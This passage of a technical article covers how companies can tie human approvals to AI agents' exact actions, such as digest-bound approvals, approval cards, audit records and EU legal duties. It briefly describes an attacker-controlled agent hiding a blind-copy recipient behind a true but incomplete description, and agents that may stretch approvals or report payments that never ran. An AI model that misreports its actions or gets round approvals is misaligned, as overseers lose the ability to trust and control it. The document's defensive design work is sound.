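1. The client, which is the program that connects the agent to the server, calls the tool.
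2. The server returns "input_required" along with its question.
3. The client shows the question to the user.
4. The client sends the original call again with the user's response attached.

The retry is new. In earlier versions, the server sent its question over a connection that had to stay open (Model Context Protocol, 2026, release announcement). The current rules also allow a server to send a question only while it is processing a client's request, so every prompt traces back to something the user or her agent started, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate.

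In form mode, the client displays a short form and returns the values the user enters. The response is "accept", "decline" or "cancel", where "cancel" means the user closed the form without choosing. A server should treat "cancel" as unanswered and perhaps ask again later. Form mode works well for choosing between two accounts or supplying a missing invoice number. Servers must not use it for passwords or payment credentials.

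A form response is weak evidence of approval. The server can establish which account the client is authorized to use, but the client produces the "accept" and usually runs on the same machine as the agent. An attacker who controls that machine could send the response without showing the form to anyone. Kodathala and colleagues also found that the response isn't tied to a particular payment.

URL mode sends the user to a web page instead:

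```
{
  "method": "elicitation/create",
  "params": {
    "mode": "url",
    "url": "…/requests/arq_93",
    "message": "Please review this payment."
  }
}
```

The client must show the page's full address and get the user's consent before opening it. It must not fetch the page in advance, and it must open the page where neither the client nor the model can read it. The server's developer can make the page require a sign-in and a passkey, which would let URL mode support an independent approval.

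In URL mode, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page. She may still refuse the payment there or close the window, so a developer who treated "accept" as approval would release the payment too early. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of the notification that signaled when the user had finished. The client now gets the outcome by retrying the call, and the server checks its own records before it runs anything.

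The server must also verify that the person who opens the page is the one whose client triggered the request. Without this check, someone could pass the link to a colleague, and the colleague's authorization would be attached to the wrong account. URL mode is therefore a poor fit for the manager's decision, because the employee's client triggered the request. The server could use elicitation to tell the employee that the payment needs approval, while the approval service contacts the manager separately.

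Some clients do not support both modes, and a server may use only the modes a client declares. If a client supports only forms, a server that needs a secure page has to refuse the action or find another way to handle it. Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard for connecting agents to the programs people use them in, has adopted the same two modes.

### Reminders, substitutes and deadlines

The invoice request expires at 18:00, so the reminder schedule has to fit into less than six hours. Cloudflare's example settings would add a second approver at 12:05 the next day, about 18 hours after the request expires. A better schedule would remind the manager at 14:00 and add her substitute at 16:00.

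Permit's defaults suit someone who is already at a screen. A request times out after five minutes, and a timeout always rejects the call. An administrator can extend the limit to at most an hour. The invoice request would expire at 12:10, or at 13:05 with the maximum extension, long before the manager answers.

A reminder should link to the original request instead of creating a new one, so that the manager doesn't find the same payment in her queue twice. Frequent reminders also add to approval fatigue.

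Once the service adds the substitute at 16:00, either she or the manager can decide. The service should accept the first valid decision and close the request for the other, unless company policy requires two approvals. It should escalate only when nobody answers. If it also escalated after a refusal, an agent's request could pass from one approver to the next until someone agreed.

The company can't recall a sent email, so the review page has to show the current state of the request. If the corrected invoice for 5,200 euros arrives at 14:30, and the company's software withdraws the original request, a manager who opens the emailed link at 16:10 sees a page that shows the withdrawal and has no approve button. The corrected invoice goes to the finance director as a new request.

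## Tying an approval to one exact action

A passkey can show that the manager answered at 16:10, but not what she agreed to. The agent or another program could change the amount or the account number between her answer and the transfer. The approval service therefore has to tie her answer to all the details of one payment, so that nobody can use it for a different payment.

### The rule for European payments

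Banks had this problem before AI agents did. A code that confirms only a customer's identity would work for any transfer in her name, including one a thief had substituted for hers. The EU regulation's chapter on *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* therefore requires dynamic linking. The bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee and generate a code specific to both. Any change to either invalidates the code. The bank must also protect the information it displays, because a payer who sees the wrong amount could approve a payment she didn't intend.

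The regulation does not require a particular technology for the code, which can be a one-time password or a digital signature, according to the recitals (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018). Gervais points to Secure Payment Confirmation, a draft web standard that takes a similar approach. The browser displays the payment details, and the party relying on the signature checks that the signed details match the transaction it expects.

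Amount and payee identify a bank transfer fairly well, but they don't distinguish between two 4,800-euro invoices from the same supplier. Many agent actions have no amount. An email has recipients, a subject, a body and perhaps attachments, and changing any of them could do harm. An approval for an agent's action therefore needs to cover every argument of the call.

### What a broader "yes" leaves open

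If the manager approves the payment tool as a whole, the agent can pay any amount to anyone. If she approves a session, her approval may also cover tools that the agent hasn't used yet. If she approves a summary that the agent wrote, such as "Pay supplier 7 for the March delivery", the actual call may still contain a different amount or account.

An approval can stop matching the agent's action even without an attack. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, imagines an employee who approves an agent's purchase of machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different shipping address. The employee has passed her identity check, but she has not seen the new order. Tsipursky argues that the system should cancel the approval and ask her again.

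More detailed access tokens don't necessarily tie an approval to one exact action. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual's draft standard submitted to the IETF, gives the example of transaction tokens, which carry the context of a call from one program to the next. These tokens identify a program but don't show that a person approved the exact action.

### From a tool call to a digest

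Kodathala and colleagues call their experimental gateway Agent Step-Up. It handles a held action as follows:

1. The agent sends a tool call to the gateway, which runs on a separate machine.
2. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form, called an effect descriptor, and computes its digest.
3. If policy holds the call, the gateway stores the descriptor and gives the agent only an opaque identifier.
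4. The approver's phone loads an approval card that the gateway built from the descriptor.
5. If she approves, her passkey signs a challenge that includes the digest.
6. The agent returns with the identifier, and the gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored call.

For the invoice, the main part of the descriptor might look like this:

```
{"account":"DE…7731","amount":4800,"class":"pay",
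 "currency":"EUR","invoice":"2291",
 "payee":"supplier-7","tool":"bank.pay"}
```

The full descriptor also identifies the user, the session and the agent, and includes the request's issue and expiry times. It leaves out the agent's explanation because the explanation doesn't affect what the bank does.

The standard form matters because a program can write the same action in several ways. *CAVA* (2026), a protocol for identifying agent actions, notes that if a policy decision applies only to the raw text of a call, it may not cover a differently worded call with the same effect. The gateway therefore makes file paths absolute, puts email addresses in lower case and splits shell commands into a program and its arguments. It allows at most one amount and one currency in a call, so it is clear which figure to check.

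The descriptor should contain the supplier's account number, not just a reference such as "supplier-7". Otherwise, if the payment program looked up the number after the approval, someone could change the supplier's record during the wait. The money would then go to a different account, although the digest still matched. Similarly, when Agent Step-Up runs a call on its own machine, it follows symbolic links, which are shortcuts to other files, before it computes the digest.

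The next step is to write the descriptor as an exact sequence of bytes. These two JSON objects mean the same thing:

```
{"amount": 4800, "currency": "EUR"}
{"currency":"EUR","amount":4.8e3}
```

Hashing the two objects as they stand would give two different digests. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS) prevents this by sorting the field names, removing optional spaces and fixing one way to write each number. Both objects become `{"amount":4800,"currency":"EUR"}`. The receipt format in IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) uses JCS so that separate programs can compute the same hash for the same action. However, JCS doesn't interpret text, so "4800" and "4800.00" in quotation marks remain different, and the gateway has to resolve such differences before applying JCS.

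The gateway then computes the action digest *h*:

h = SHA-256(JCS(descriptor))

SHA-256 turns input of any length into a 256-bit digest. Changing the amount in an action's descriptor by one cent gives an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two descriptors with the same digest. The digest identifies the action but doesn't indicate whether the action is safe.

### What the passkey signs

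The phone doesn't sign *h* directly. The gateway puts it in a small object with four other fields and hashes the object to get the challenge *c*:

c = SHA-256(JCS({tag, digest: h, approval_id, nonce, grant_digest}))

The tag marks the signature as an approval, so a signature made for another purpose can't take its place. The approval identifier refers to one held action. The grant digest is empty unless the approver also allows similar actions later. Keeping the fields separate in a JSON object avoids ambiguity. If they were joined, "12" followed by "3" would give the same text as "1" followed by "23".

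The challenge includes a nonce, a random value that the gateway uses only once, so two approvals of identical calls have different challenges. Someone who recorded the first signature can't reuse it for the second approval, because it doesn't match the new challenge.

An expiry time limits how long an approval can be used. Tsipursky suggests that a permission lasting five minutes is easier to audit than one that lasts all afternoon. A short limit also leaves less time for the facts behind the decision to change.

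An approval with an expiry time can still be used more than once before it expires. The AuthZEN profile leaves it to the company's own systems to prevent this. Agent Step-Up prevents it by changing the approval from "approved" to "used" in one indivisible step, so two processes can't both use it.

If the gateway crashes after marking the approval as used but before confirming the payment, the approval is gone but the bank may not have paid. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026), a design for single-use passes, handles the same problem by keeping the original request and following the receiving service's rules for retries, rather than using the pass a second time. For the invoice, the gateway would resend the stored payment with its original idempotency key.

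### What the manager's approval can release

Suppose the manager approves the 4,800 euro payment at 16:10, and the company has not withdrawn it. The agent then returns with the approval identifier. If it sends only the identifier, the gateway executes the stored call. If it also sends arguments, the gateway computes their digest and compares it with *h*:

| Call after the approval | Result |
|---|---|
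| 4,800 euros for invoice 2291, to the approved account | Runs once |
| 5,200 euros, otherwise the same | Digest differs, nothing runs |
| 4,600 euros, otherwise the same | Digest differs, nothing runs |
| 4,800 euros to another account | Digest differs, nothing runs |
| The approved payment a second time | Approval already used |

For the 5,200 euros, the gateway returns an "effect_mismatch" error. The agent has to submit a new request, which goes to the finance director.

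The comparison also blocks the cheaper payment, because a digest shows only that something changed, not whether the change is an improvement. Tsipursky would require a new decision only when important terms change, but the gateway can't distinguish an important change from a corrected typo in the payment reference. The company could leave the reference out of the digest, but then the agent could write anything there.

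Executing the stored call avoids most of these comparisons. It is also safer than reading the arguments from the agent's run state, which someone may have edited while the call awaited approval. Kodathala and colleagues reproduced this weakness in several agent frameworks. When another service has to execute the action, their gateway can issue a short-lived token that contains the digest. The service checks the token against the call and accepts each token only once.

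The digest comparison, like the AuthZEN profile's fresh check, doesn't catch the supplier's correction if the agent overlooks it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that ties an approval to the state of the relevant records as well as to the action. If the company approves payment of an invoice and then blocks the vendor, the old approval stops working.

For invoice 2291, EffectMatch's approach could include the invoice's version number among the recorded facts, so the supplier's correction at 14:30 would invalidate the request. The developer has to choose these facts carefully. If the version number also changed whenever a colleague added a comment, harmless edits would cancel approvals.

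### What belongs on the approval card

A digest protects an action whether or not it is the right one. People can't read a digest, so the approval card has to show what it covers. Gervais argues that the interface should take the important details from the same structured description that the executing service will enforce.

Kodathala and colleagues illustrate the difference with an email. A user asks an agent to send a weekly report to her boss. The agent, which an attacker controls, adds a second address as a blind copy. It describes the action as "Sending report.txt to boss@example.test with the subject 'Weekly report'". This description is true but omits the second recipient, so an approver who reads only the description can't notice the blind copy.

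The gateway builds its card from the call instead, so the second address appears in the title. Shortened, it looks like this:

```
SEND to "boss@example.test", "collector@example.test"

Risk: 2 recipients

arg.to:       "boss@example.test"        [recipient]
arg.bcc:      "collector@example.test"   [recipient]
arg.subject:  "Weekly report"            [text]
arg.body:     "<report placeholder>"     [text]

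Agent's explanation (UNTRUSTED, may be false):
Sending report.txt to boss@example.test with the
subject 'Weekly report'.
```

The card's title lists every recipient, account, web address and file path that the call affects, whichever field it came from. The card also shows each value's type, using quotation marks to distinguish the text "true" from the yes-or-no value true, so two different calls can't produce the same card. Names that the agent chose always appear with the prefix "arg.", so an argument called "Verified" doesn't look like text from the gateway.

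The card shows long values only up to a limit, with a button to expand them. The gateway makes invisible characters visible, so they can't push part of a command off the screen. It also flags calls that pass code to an interpreter, because a short command can contain a whole program whose effects the card can't list. The agent's explanation is collapsed by default. It may help the approver understand why the agent requested the action, but she should base her decision on the other fields.

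Showing only the payee and the amount would make the card quicker to read. That might be enough for a bank transfer, but in the email example it would leave out the subject and the body. Even an approval card for a payment can mislead if it shows a name while the approval applies to an account. Kodathala and colleagues found that a sample card for Google's Agent Payments Protocol displays a name that the merchant chose, while the protocol identifies the payee by a separate number. Two different payees could therefore look identical.

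The card should also help the approver decide. Tsipursky recommends showing which records would change and what the consequences would be, and letting the approver refuse, ask a question or pass the decision to someone with different authority. For the invoice, the manager would probably want a link to the purchase order. The link isn't an argument of the payment, but the card can include it as long as it comes from the company's records and not from the agent.

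An approval decision has to refer to the version the approver saw, because the agent's run may move on while the page is open. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a decision record for a web publishing system, describes one approval screen that compared a digest of what the reviewer had seen with the agent's current turn, and another that received no digest to compare. The new design is fail-closed, meaning it blocks an action when the required evidence is missing. The check belongs in the code that releases the action, because approvals from every screen have to pass through it.

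### How ADR 0030 and ZeroGate compare

Kodathala and colleagues don't claim to have invented digest-bound approval. One of the closest earlier designs is in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source collection of security controls. Microsoft's announcement (2026) lists approval workflows with quorum logic, which require a set number of approvers to agree.

ADR 0030 specifies how such an approval applies to one action. An ADR, or architecture decision record, explains a design choice and its consequences. Under ADR 0030, the system hashes the whole action, blocks execution if the digest has changed and marks the approval as used when the action runs. A language model's opinion cannot count as a human approval. According to Kodathala and colleagues, Microsoft accepted ADR 0030 on 11 June 2026. In Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records*, "accepted" means the developers have implemented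 the choice.

ADR 0030 differs from Agent Step-Up mainly in that the approver does not sign the action. It also leaves the surrounding application to build the card and keep the approval away from the agent's machine. A company could therefore implement ADR 0030's digest correctly and still show the manager a misleading summary.

ZeroGate uses a signed object called an ActionPass, which permits one exact action for a short time. An approval service reviews the proposed action and signs the pass. Just before execution, a trusted program reconstructs the action from the request it is about to send, including a hash of the content. A local gate checks the reconstructed action against the pass, and a single database transaction marks the nonce as used and records the decision.

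In Wang's example, an agent asks for authority to refund up to 100 units of currency, and company policy allows up to 60. A pass for a refund of 40 does not permit a refund of 30, even though 30 is within the policy, so the agent needs a new pass.

| | Agent Step-Up | ADR 0030 | ZeroGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs the approval | The approver, with her passkey | No approver signature | The approval service |
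| What runs | The stored call | An action whose digest still matches | The outgoing request, after a check against the pass |
| Who builds the card | The gateway | The surrounding application | Not part of the tested design |

ZeroGate's method suits large uploads because the gate can check a hash of the file instead of storing the file while it waits for approval. But the program that sends the request must not change the request after the check. Agent Step-Up's gateway has less to compare because it both stores and executes the call.

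Systems can also compute different hashes for the same action if they format its JSON differently. ZeroGate sorts JSON fields but does not claim to follow JCS. Microsoft's code writes decimal numbers in Python's format, so 4800 may become "4800.0" where JCS has "4800". A checker written in another language could then reject a valid approval, which would inconvenience the manager but wouldn't release the wrong payment.

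Wang also points out that a pass is single-use only within one database. If a company ran separate gates in two regions, each with its own list of used nonces, both could accept a copy of the same pass. The gates need to share a list, or each pass has to name the one gate that may accept it.

### Standing grants

Approving every call separately becomes tedious when an agent repeats a harmless action. Agent Step-Up therefore has an "allow similar" option, which creates a standing grant. The gateway builds the grant from the approved call, and the agent cannot set its terms. The challenge includes the grant's digest, so the approver's passkey signs the terms along with the first action.

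Every argument keeps its approved value unless the grant explicitly allows it to vary. Only amounts, up to a limit, and free text, up to a set length, may vary. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses always stay fixed. The grant applies to one tool in one session, with limits on the number of uses, the total amount and the time.

Suppose the manager approves a 40 euro order for printer paper and allows similar orders that day:

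| Field | Rule for later orders |
|---|---|
| Supplier and account | Same as the approved order |
| Currency | Euros |
| Amount | At most 40 euros |
| Delivery note | Any text up to 200 characters |
| Number of orders | At most 5 |
| Total | At most 150 euros |
| Expiry | 18:00 |

Three more orders of 40 euros would bring the total to 120. A fourth order of 40 euros would exceed the limit and need a new decision, but one of 30 euros would not. An order from a different supplier would need a new decision whatever its price.

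Free text is the weakest part of a grant. A delivery note can do little damage, but an email body can contain anything, and 200 characters are enough for a password or a bank account number. A grant that lets the body vary restricts who receives the message but not what it reveals. The company might keep the body fixed or offer no grants for email.

A standing grant also makes a careless approval more damaging. If the manager ticks the box on a card she hasn't read and the payee is wrong, the company can lose the first 40 euros and another 150 afterwards. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who accepts 30% of cards without reading them. When the agent tried to extend an approval to a new recipient, offering grants raised the attack's success rate from 30% to 70%. For a simulated approver who read the main fields but sometimes missed a difference, offering grants lowered the rate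 from 20% to zero. These reading habits are assumptions, but the results suggest that the card should leave the box unticked and display the grant's limits as prominently as the first payment.

### Does exact approval create too many requests?

Tying each approval to one exact action makes the queue longer. Paying 20 invoices takes one decision if a person approves the whole session, but 20 if they approve each payment. For someone who answers 50 prompts a day, approval fatigue could cancel out the benefit of the extra precision.

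The objection is partly right, but a company can decide how exact approvals must be separately from how often it requires them. The selection policy determines which actions wait for approval, and the digest determines what each approval covers. A company can let the 40 euro paper order run without approval and still require an exact approval for the 4,800 euro invoice. Putting calls in a standard form also avoids repeated requests when only the spacing or the order of the fields has changed.

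Batching also reduces the number of decisions. The European rule allows one authentication code for a batch of payments if the code is specific to the total amount and the payees. A question submitted to the EBA, the EU's banking authority, describes market concern about how to link a code to a batch file with thousands of account numbers.

A digest keeps the implementation simple because its length is the same for two payments or two thousand. It can also be stricter than the rule's wording. If a batch pays 4,800 euros to one supplier and 700 to another, swapping the amounts would leave the total and the payees unchanged but would change a digest of the whole list.

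The manager still has to read the list, and a correction to one invoice invalidates the approval for all of them, so small batches are more practical than large ones. They work best for similar payments that the company can review against the same information. For recurring orders whose amounts vary, the company can use a standing grant without knowing every payment in advance.

### What an exact approval cannot prevent

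A forged invoice can still fool the manager, even if the card is accurate. She might also approve under pressure from a colleague, or know that the payment is improper and approve it anyway. A second approver could help in these cases, but a better digest could not.

Exact approval also does not protect against actions that policy doesn't hold for review or that bypass the gateway. If the agent may email known suppliers without approval, it can send one supplier a competitor's price list, and the manager won't be asked to review the email.

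## Records, responsibility and legal duties

An approver can accept a forged invoice even when the approval card is accurate and the digest is exact. When the company discovers the forgery, it has to find out who approved the payment, what information that person had and which rule sent them the request. These details are spread across several programs, so the company needs an approval record that combines them.

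### What an OAuth log can show

For invoice 2291, the authorization server's log would contain the employee's consent at 12:00 and the token issued to the purchasing agent, with its scope and its expiry at 13:00. If the manager approves the payment at 16:10, the server adds an entry for a new token. The bank's log would contain a payment of 4,800 euros. An investigator with both logs could establish that the agent had permission to make payments, but not that this payment waited four hours for a manager's approval.

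Logs can attribute an action to an agent only if the agent has its own identity. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) describes insurance companies whose agents decide claims while signed in as human adjusters, so the logs attribute the decisions to the adjusters. The Foundation recommends logging who issued each token, which agent received it, whom the agent acts for, what the token permits and for how long, and what the final service decided. An investigator could use those entries to reconstruct the delegation, but not a person's approval of the action.

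*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from the industry project Coalition for Secure AI, lists log fields that include the reason for each policy decision, the policy version and an identifier that links events in one workflow. The list has no field for the approver, although the paper's event types include "consent.granted" and "consent.denied". AWS would log the reviewer's identity, the reason and the time for every decision.

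A company that combined all three lists would still have no record of what the approver saw. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes the related argument that, in high-risk uses of AI, logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss failures in delegation and human oversight.

### A completed record for the invoice

Suppose the supplier never corrected the invoice and the manager approved it at 16:10. The finished record could look like this:

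| Part | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| User and agent | employee-42, through purchasing-agent | Access token |
| Proposed action | Pay 4,800 euros to account DE…7731 for invoice 2291, with the action digest | Gateway |
| Policy reason | Payments above 1,000 euros need a manager; policy version 14; evaluation eval_81 | Policy decision point |
| Information displayed | Stored copy of the approval card, with the linked purchase order | Approval service |
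| Approver | manager-17, confirmed with a passkey; may approve up to 5,000 euros | Approval service and staff directory |
| Decision and reason | Approved: "Matches the order, goods received" | Manager |
| Times | Proposed 12:05, card opened 16:07, decided 16:10, paid 16:11 | Gateway and approval service |
| Executed action | Same digest as the proposed action | Gateway |
| Result | Transfer completed, with the bank's reference number | Bank |

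The agent directly supplies only one of these entries, the call it proposed. AWS recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the execution history. If the card includes the reasoning, the record should keep it too, because a misleading explanation might be why the manager approved the call.

The company should store the card itself, or the exact data and the version of the page that displayed it. If it rebuilt the card a year later with a newer page design, an auditor could see a warning that the manager never saw.

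The approval service should record the decision before the payment runs, and the gateway should add the result afterwards. If an approved record has no result, the company knows to check with the bank.

If the supplier in the example sends a correction, there are two records. The record for 4,800 euros ends at 14:30 with the status "cancelled" and has no approver. The record for 5,200 euros names the finance director and refers to the cancelled request. Refused and expired requests also need records, or nobody could tell that an agent had asked four managers before one agreed.

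The manager's reason is the hardest entry to keep informative, because many people will type "ok" if the form requires a reason for every approval. The company might require one only for refusals, where the agent needs it, and for approvals of large payments.

### Who could have changed the record?

An ordinary database entry is editable. An administrator could replace "denied" with "approved" and leave no trace, unless the database separately logs such changes.

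A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable. One common method is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Editing entry 40 of the log changes its hash and every hash after it. But someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all. Kodathala and colleagues therefore add a secret key to the hash calculation in their gateway, so an intruder without the key can't rebuild the chain. The company should also keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere, because deleting the newest entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid.

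The keyed log is less useful to an outside auditor. The auditor needs the key to check the hashes, and anyone with the key could have forged them. If the manager denies that she approved the payment, the log can't settle the dispute, because the company had the key.

A passkey signature can help here because the private key stays in the manager's authenticator. An auditor can check the signature with the public key and the identifier of the website that registered it, without contacting the gateway. She also needs the stored action so that she can recompute its digest, and evidence that the passkey belonged to the manager at the time.

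The signature proves that the manager's authenticator signed this digest for this request. Kodathala and colleagues distinguish this from proof that she saw the payment's details, which also requires an honest approval page. The signature covers the request's issue and expiry times, but only the gateway's log records when she made her decision.

Signatures can't reveal a missing record. If the company deleted an embarrassing refusal, the remaining signatures would still be valid, but the hash chain would break. A tamper-evident log is probably enough for a 40 euro paper order, but it makes sense to have both the log and signatures for payments that could end in a dispute.

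Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes and found that none produces an approval record an outsider could verify. The runtimes store approvals as unsigned flags in the run state. This finding comes from reading the runtimes' interfaces, not from an experiment.

### Who answers for which failure

An agent can't pay damages or lose its job. The OpenID Foundation argues that every agent's identity must be traceable to a liable person or company, and suggests the liability rules of card networks as a model. Its members also point out that existing business rules apply to agents. If an agent carries out a transaction for a partner in an investment firm, the firm has the same regulatory duties as if the partner had done it herself.

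The company that operates the agent has the most responsibility because it chooses the policy, the approvers, their workload and what the card displays. The identity provider, which signs people in and issues tokens, is responsible for checking that the manager's account is hers and for disabling it when she leaves, but it cannot judge an invoice. The bank must check the token and any payment details that come with it, in addition to meeting its own duties under payment law. The manager is responsible for the decision she makes based on what she was shown.

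| What went wrong | Evidence in the record | Who should answer first |
|---|---|---|
| The card showed a different account from the one paid | The stored card and the proposed action differ | The company |
| The bank paid 5,200 euros on an approval for 4,800 | The executed action has a different digest | The company's gateway team, or the bank if its token specified the amount |
| Someone else answered as the manager | Sign-in and passkey registration entries | The identity provider, or the manager if she shared her PIN |
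| The card showed that the goods had not arrived, and the manager approved | The stored card and her reason | The manager |

This table divides up the work of preventing failures, but legal liability depends on contracts and national law. The division works only if each party does its own checks, so the Coalition for Secure AI wants authorization enforced at every step and at the final service, not just at the company's gateway.

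### When an approver cannot fairly carry the blame

Suppose a company gives a manager 300 approval requests a day and one hour to review them. She has 12 seconds for each, which is not enough to open a purchase order. If she approves a forged invoice, the failure is mainly the company's, although she is the easiest person to blame because her name is next to the decision.

The approver may also lack information or authority. If the supplier's account number changed last week and the approval card didn't mention it, she had no reason to suspect the invoice. A manager who needs her director's permission to refuse a payment isn't really deciding whether to pay it, so her approval only adds a name to the record.

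There is still a case for holding approvers responsible, because someone who knows that nobody will question her approvals has less reason to read the requests. This argument applies only where reading could have changed the outcome. If an approval card showed an unknown account in its title, and a manager had ten minutes to review it and the right to refuse, it is fair to ask why she approved the request.

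The record can help distinguish these cases if it includes how many requests were waiting and how long she took to decide after opening the card. Two seconds is good evidence that she didn't read the card, but three minutes is little evidence that she did, since she may have been on the phone.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act's duties on logs and human oversight apply to high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists stand-alone uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every system in those areas is high-risk. Annex I concerns AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices probably falls outside both annexes, but the same company's agent for screening job applicants probably falls under Annex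 III.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I systems to 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need for compliance were late.

A system already on the market on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Agents often get new models and tools, so their operators will need to know which changes count as significant.

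### Does the Act require approval of each action?

The EU AI Act does not generally require an approval queue. Articles 12, 14 and 26 require records, effective oversight and capable overseers, and some companies could comply without a queue.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. RGPD's *Article 12*, another copy of the text, says the logs are for identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release and monitoring its operation. The general rule doesn't mention an approver or an approval card. But for remote biometric identification, which recognizes people at a distance, the logs must identify the people who verified the result, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.12*.

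Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, and override its output or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

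A stop button can't reverse a payment that has already left the bank. Approval in advance may be the only effective oversight for irreversible actions, so Article 14 could in practice require a queue for some high-risk agents. It is uncertain whether regulators will interpret it this way. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying these articles.

The Act does require specific approvals in two situations, both concerning biometric identification. Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. Under Article 26, police who use such a system on recorded material to search for a suspect generally need authorization from a judge or an administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours.

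The rest of Article 26 is more relevant to an ordinary company because it covers deployers, the organizations that use high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This makes part of the argument about fair blame a legal duty for the employer. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticized the draft Act for including little about the overseers' own responsibilities.

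Deployers must also tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Adding a human approver doesn't remove the second duty, because it also covers systems that only assist.

How regulators will test human oversight is not settled. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the approver has a button to refuse an action, but it could not show whether she notices when she should use it.

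### Automated decisions about people

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies to agents that handle personal data, whether or not they are high-risk. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Rejecting a job applicant can be such a decision, but paying a company's invoice is not. When the GDPR allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can still demand that a human intervene.

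Approval by a person can take a decision out of this category if she really reviews it. Under the EU data protection authorities' guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and token involvement does not count. It would be hard to defend a recruiter's approval as real review if she had 12 seconds per applicant. Approval by a model does not qualify, because a model isn't a person.

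The policy that selects actions for human review also affects which decisions are solely automated. If an agent holds doubtful applications for a recruiter and rejects the rest itself, those rejections are solely automated, however carefully the recruiter reads the applications she receives. For decisions like these, the policy should hold actions based on their effect on the person, not on the agent's confidence.

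### Industry guidance from 2026

Published guidance is more detailed than the law about what to log, but it isn't binding.

NIST issued a request for information about AI agents' security that covered threats, security practices, assessment methods and deployment environments. The request creates no duties. In its response of 6 March 2026, the OpenID Foundation advised NIST to state clearly that users and agents must not share credentials. The Foundation also asked for explicit limits on token lifetimes, after its members found tokens in live systems that lasted four months.

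Like South, the Foundation prefers limits set in advance to approval of every action, which supports a selective queue like the purchasing company's.

The Coalition for Secure AI approved its paper on 20 March 2026. The paper's requirements use "MUST" in capitals, but they bind a company only if it adopts them, for instance in a contract. The paper recommends human involvement or additional checks for irreversible or high-impact actions, and its main example is an agent that processes invoices. One of its sample rules allows payments of up to 5,000 to approved suppliers if the risk score is below 70. Under that rule, the 4,800 euro invoice could be paid without the manager seeing it.

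AWS's guidance, written for its own customers, recommends logging the reviewer, reason and time. Those records would be useful evidence in an audit, but they would not establish that a company had met the AI Act's requirements.

### Keeping the records and controlling access

Article 26 requires deployers to keep the automatic logs of a high-risk system that they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. National accounting rules will often require the company to keep payment records for the invoice for years. The GDPR allows personal data to be kept only as long as its purpose requires, so the company needs a reason to keep each part of the record and a date for deleting it.

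Complete approval records can be a privacy risk. An approval card for an email contains the whole message, so an archive of cards becomes a second copy of the company's most sensitive correspondence. The company could keep the names, times and digests for several years, but encrypt the cards' contents and delete them sooner. After the deletion, an auditor can still verify the signature but can no longer tell what the manager approved.

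A hash chain complicates deletion, because removing text from an old entry breaks the chain. The company can avoid this by storing the contents separately and putting only their hash in the chain. Someone could still recover a short deleted entry, such as an amount, by hashing every likely value until one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a random value to the contents before hashing them, and deleting that value along with the contents.

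The agent has no need to read or change these records. The manager should be able to see her own decisions, and an auditor should be able to read the records but not edit them. If one approval service serves several companies, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends separating their log collection, retention and searches, so that no company can search another's payments.

The records also show how people work, including how many requests the manager answers and how long she takes over each. A company can use these figures to notice that she is overloaded, but using them to rank approvers by speed would reward the people who read the least.

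## Testing whether the approval mechanism holds

An approval record can show afterwards that a payment went out without a valid approval. Tests can find the same fault before any money moves, and they don't need a manager. A tester connects the agent to a mock bank, lets a script play the approver and checks five things:

- whether a held payment stays held;
- whether only the approved payment runs;
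- whether it runs once;
- whether an expired approval fails;
- whether the request survives a restart.

The results should come from the mock bank's log, because the agent may report a payment that never happened. Lecture slides from UT Austin likewise recommend checking the recorded effects against the outside world.

### What ten agent runtimes do by default

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent's loop and executes its tool calls. They tested nine by running a test program in an isolated environment, with a stub in place of the language model so that the results did not depend on a model's choices. For the tenth, OpenClaw, they read the released code. They did not test Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, which are proprietary.

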